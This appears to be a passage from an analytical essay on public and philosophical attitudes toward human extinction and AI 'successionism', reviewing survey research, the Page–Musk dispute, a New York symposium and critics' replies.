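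*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested why people think extinction is bad, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was bigger. Someone concerned mainly with the victims will choose the gap between no deaths and 80%, while someone concerned mainly with the loss of humanity and its future will choose the gap between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues describe the second person as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

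They then changed the story in four ways. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the story | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 | not used | not used |
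| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47 | 29 | not used | not used |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 | not used | not used |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants will enjoy a utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The sterility story is the closest to a peaceful handover, because nobody dies early. It doubled the British figure, although the American increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people apparently mind the end of humanity itself, and mind it more when they are no longer focused on mass death. The story still involves other harms, since most people who become sterile in it presumably never agreed to it.

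The utopia story produced the largest change. A successionist could explain this by saying that people mainly regret losing a long and happy future, which conscious machines could have instead, while a critic could say that people want *humans* to have that future. The experiment can't be used to test which explanation is right, because its extinction outcome permanently ends human life and also destroys all human knowledge and culture, which might survive with an AI successor. Researchers could separate the two losses by adding an outcome in which people stop having children and happy, conscious machines inherit everything humans have made.

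Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides philosophers into three camps that help to interpret these answers. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, for instance through violence. On further-loss views, the disappearance of humanity is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humans. Someone with an equivalence view has full grounds to object to machines that kill everyone, but no grounds to object to a painless handover that everyone has freely chosen. Most people who read the basic story answered as if they held an equivalence view, but many answered differently when reminded of the future, so they may not have thought about the future at first.

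In both Britain and the United States, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. If anything, these results suggest that reflection makes the end of humanity seem worse, even though people with high scores are less ready to condemn harmless taboo acts.

Coleman and colleagues also asked Americans to rate a list of reasons for thinking extinction good or bad. The highest-rated reasons were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. A successor that continued human science and art would partly answer the first reason, and a gentle handover would answer the third. The second would still apply unless machines count as a future generation. But these ratings don't show what people would have said unprompted, and McHugh and colleagues have shown that people readily endorse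 reasons that played no part in their judgement.

Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe with great suffering, so they were probably also not thinking about a handover. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans could choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war. Someone who hears only that AI should replace humanity may well picture a similar catastrophe, and so respond to a more violent proposal than Faggella's.

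### Whether people treat human survival as sacred

People do not seem to hold humanity's survival sacred in the strictest sense, which would mean refusing to rank it against ordinary goods. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 251 Americans ranked eight priorities for society, and reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another survey, the median American thought extinction would have to be 30% likely this century before preventing it should come first.

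The surveys don't show that people would agree to be replaced. A father who puts off buying new tyres accepts a small risk to his children, but he would still refuse to sell one of them. The surveys were about accepting risk, whereas successionism is more like asking people to trade humanity away deliberately.

Teaching people to reason about the risk made little difference to their priorities. Coleman and colleagues gave some of 568 participants a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an event by how much is at stake. Those participants then gave extinction the same priority as those who hadn't had the lesson. In an experiment with 1,000 people, a different exercise roughly halved the probability at which participants thought preventing extinction should become the top priority, but it didn't change how they allocated resources. Either people don't base their priorities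 on these beliefs, or the exercises were too short to change their priorities.

Opinion polls also suggest that horror is far from a universal response to the prospect of human extinction. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The title's "don't care" is unfair to someone who could name only two issues and is struggling to pay the rent, but many voters who expect extinction still rank other issues above it. A 2026 YouGov survey found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 45% were not.

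The poll that comes closest to asking about replacement was sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to replace humans with AI. In the poll, 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements, and *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that they rejected an AI race "focused on human replacement". The institute's statement on its principles (Future of Life Institute, 2026) also reports that 83% agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". A voter could agree with that because she fears for her job or distrusts chatbots, without ever having heard of successionism.

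People have firmer views on whether anyone should build conscious machines. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, excluding people with no opinion, 66% of a nationally representative American sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The figure comes from the AIMS (AI, Morality, and Sentience) survey, which found 58% support in 2021. The team has published both 62% and 69% for 2023, so it isn't clear whether support has risen steadily. The Sentience Institute reports that forecasters' median prediction for 2021 was 24%, well below the 58% the survey found.

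A ban on sentient AI would prohibit the only successor that Faggella considers worthy. But people may support a ban out of concern for the machines, since 71% of Americans in 2023 agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect. Similarly, someone can object to breeding animals for a miserable life without being hostile to animals.

Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Only 57% supported the ban, and the Prolific respondents also saw AI as less of a threat. Schubert and colleagues' British participants and Coleman and colleagues' American participants came from Prolific too, so the general public might judge extinction by AI more harshly than those samples did.

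### A quarrel at a party and a symposium in New York

The best-known argument about succession took place in private, and accounts of it differ. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* that Larry Page and Elon Musk argued at a party in California's Napa Valley in 2015. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page then accused him of being speciesist.

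Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a quarrel on the same subject at a party in 2013, where Musk answers the accusation by saying that he is pro-human and likes humanity. In the other account, he asks for evidence instead. Neither account comes from Page. Isaacson had close access to Musk, and Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

The New York symposium is better documented, because Vox's reporter was there. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and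 the human spirit would live on.

His reason isn't obviously better than the ones interviewers reject in dumbfounding studies. A dead novelist's books preserve something of her, but few people would tell her family that she had therefore survived. He gave his reason to a mostly sympathetic audience, so he may never have had to defend it.

### Sorting the critics' replies

Critics reply to successionists in at least four ways, and most of them use more than one.

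Some people dispute the factual claims that AI successors would be conscious, that they would be kind, or that nobody can stop them from arriving. Many Americans could dispute the first claim. In the AIMS survey, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was impossible and 40% weren't sure. If machines can't be conscious, handing them the future would put out the "flame" that Faggella wants to preserve. Even someone who only suspects this has a sound reason to reject the proposal, which Faggella would have to respect.

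Other critics appeal to one of three principles. The first is consent, which rules out replacing people against their will. It also makes a voluntary handover hard to justify, since a majority can hardly vote away the future of those who disagree. The second is partiality. Parents wouldn't let anyone swap their children for kinder and cleverer ones, and some critics feel the same about their species. Bernard Williams defended this attitude in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought that a human being could reasonably respond, "Which side are you on?" Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, so a critic has to explain how her position differs. She might say that she claims only a right to continue existing, which gives her no licence to mistreat anyone else. The third principle, which Lavazza and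 Vilaça hold, is that nothing can outweigh the worth of human life.

A third group refuses to consider the proposal. One reader of a popular blog thought that people in AI who would accept being replaced were heartless, even if replacement could never happen. Another pointed out that nobody would be surprised if you avoided a man who hoped to replace all Chinese people with robots, and asked why it should be different if he hoped to replace everybody. The second reader refuses to associate with such people, but also gives an argument for refusing.

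Finally, some people declare a view without giving a reason. In the remarks Vox quotes, Carson says what he wants but not why. But the quotations are short, and nobody in the story asks him a follow-up question. Most people in the Limerick interviews gave a reason at some point after such a declaration, so a declaration on its own is weak evidence that the speaker has no reason.

Three published replies show how mixed these groups can be.

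The first is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a broad coalition drew up in New Orleans that January. It warns of a "race to replace" humans as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, and of an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity itself. It says the race endangers national security, prosperity, privacy and democratic government, among other things. These are mostly predictions, so they belong in the first group. They are reasonable objections to a world in which machines do people's jobs, but some, such as the loss of privacy, don't apply if there are no people left. The passage states that the coalition rejects the replacement of humanity itself, but doesn't say why. One likely explanation is that a believer who thinks God made humans in his image and an atheist who cares about democracy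 can sign the same sentence only if it leaves out their reasons.

The second is the Vox essay itself, which mainly argues that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value *to* someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a principle, and a fairly strong reply to Faggella, who asks people to judge their own species as if from outside the universe. It gives humans a reason to keep going, but it gives a neutral observer no reason to prefer them, because conscious successors would presumably be valuable to themselves too. The essay also ties successionists to the authoritarian right. That may be a reason to fear what they would do with power, but it doesn't affect whether a worthy successor would be a good thing.

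The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives the third reply in an interview, *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026). She describes anti-humanism as a symptom of "some disease or malaise in society". She says that lonely, tired and uncertain people have lost faith in one another, and that some now present that loss as a more enlightened outlook. Her answer fits none of the four groups because it explains why people hold the view instead of saying what is wrong with it. Successionists do the same when they attribute their critics' objections to prejudice. Vallor could be right about why the idea is spreading even if the idea were correct. She also makes a factual argument against it in her book *The AI Mirror*, where she maintains that today's AI systems reflect human data back at us and are not minds.

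### Whether the critics are dumbfounded

The best evidence that humanists lack arguments against replacement comes from people on their own side. In 2023 the critic Adam Kirsch published a book about thinkers who welcome the end of humanity. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis, complains that Kirsch's humanism gives him "very little purchase" against them and that he finally surrenders. The Vox essay also concedes that classical humanism has no good answer to what our species should become.

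People can fail to win an argument and still have a reason for their view, though. Kirsch finds it hard to refute the prediction that humans will someday go extinct, but that doesn't commit him to liking it. Commonweal (2023) published several responses to the same book. In one, Nolen Gertz argued that anti-humanism and transhumanism weaken social responsibility and embolden the people who are destroying the planet, which is a reason for objecting even if he is wrong.

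Most of these critics are therefore not dumbfounded in the strict sense. This is predictable, because people who can't explain their objections seldom publish essays about them. The published replies don't show how the general public would respond, and researchers don't seem to have asked. A finished essay also can't show whether the writer's reasons came before the verdict. Haidt would suspect that Vallor and Lavazza recoiled first and built their arguments afterwards.

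Researchers could interview ordinary people about succession, but they couldn't copy the interviews about Julie and Mark. In those, the interviewer can insist that the siblings came to no harm because the siblings are fictional. A harm-free story about succession would have to stipulate that the machines are conscious and kind, that everyone consented and that nobody died early. Participants would have good reason to doubt each of these claims, since people who build AI disagree about several of them. Royzman and colleagues found that students didn't believe comparable assurances even in the story about the siblings.

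Even if participants accepted all of it, the story would still end with no human beings, and successionists and their critics disagree about whether that is a harm. An interviewer who said "but nobody was harmed" would be taking Faggella's side. A person who then fell silent might have no reason for objecting, or the interviewer might have just ruled her reason out.

### Whether the proponents hold intelligence sacred

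Some critics reply that successionists themselves worship intelligence or progress, and the successionists' own words give this some support. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, calls it a "meta-religion" and talks about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Faggella speaks of a precious flame. When Page called Musk a speciesist, he treated a preference for humans as a moral offence, which is how people respond when something sacred is violated.

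But religious language is weak evidence of a sacred value, just as the word "disgusting" is weak evidence of nausea. To find out whether Verdon holds intelligence sacred, someone would have to ask him whether he would accept a permanent limit on AI in exchange for a great benefit to people. The questionnaire on absolute opposition would work well with its statement reversed to say that no law should restrict advanced AI, however great the risks.

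Successionists would probably give different answers. Faggella sets conditions that a successor must meet, and intelligence alone doesn't satisfy them, though he might refuse to trade consciousness for anything. Sutton mostly makes predictions. The researcher on the balcony seemed to require very little of a successor, and an interviewer who pressed him for reasons might have documented the first case of moral dumbfounding in a successionist. Researchers who study only the critics can't tell whether critics run out of reasons sooner than successionists do.

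### Anger at the question and at the offer

Successionists seem to expect to be penalized for their view, as Robert, the hospital administrator, was for considering a forbidden trade-off. Vox's reporter could attend the symposium only if she agreed to name only the keynote speakers, because the other attendees knew their view was taboo. The blog reader who found a purely hypothetical attitude heartless was condemning a thought, as the sacred value protection model predicts.

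The penalty can't be very severe for everyone, since Sutton publicly argued for succession in 2023 and received the Turing Award less than two years later. It also depends on the audience, since at the symposium it took courage to want AI to remain a tool. Critics elsewhere may risk the same penalty if they answer the proposal at length, so some may prefer a short declaration, whatever their reasons for opposing it.

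If some people hold humanity's survival sacred, the backfire effect among settlers and refugees suggests that promises of a wonderful future should offend them more than a plain prediction that machines will take over. However, the money in those deals would have gone to the people making the sacrifice or to their nation, while most of the bliss Faggella describes would go to humanity's successors. He is asking people for a sacrifice that would mainly benefit others.

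Faggella also appeals not to money but to consciousness and moral value, which many people already treat as sacred. Tetlock's work on reframing suggests that people tolerate a taboo trade-off better when a speaker presents it as a choice between two sacred things. The two lines of research therefore lead to opposite predictions about how people would react to Faggella's speech. An experiment could test them by giving one group a bare account of a peaceful handover, a second group the same account with great wealth for the last human generation, and a third group the account with the flame.
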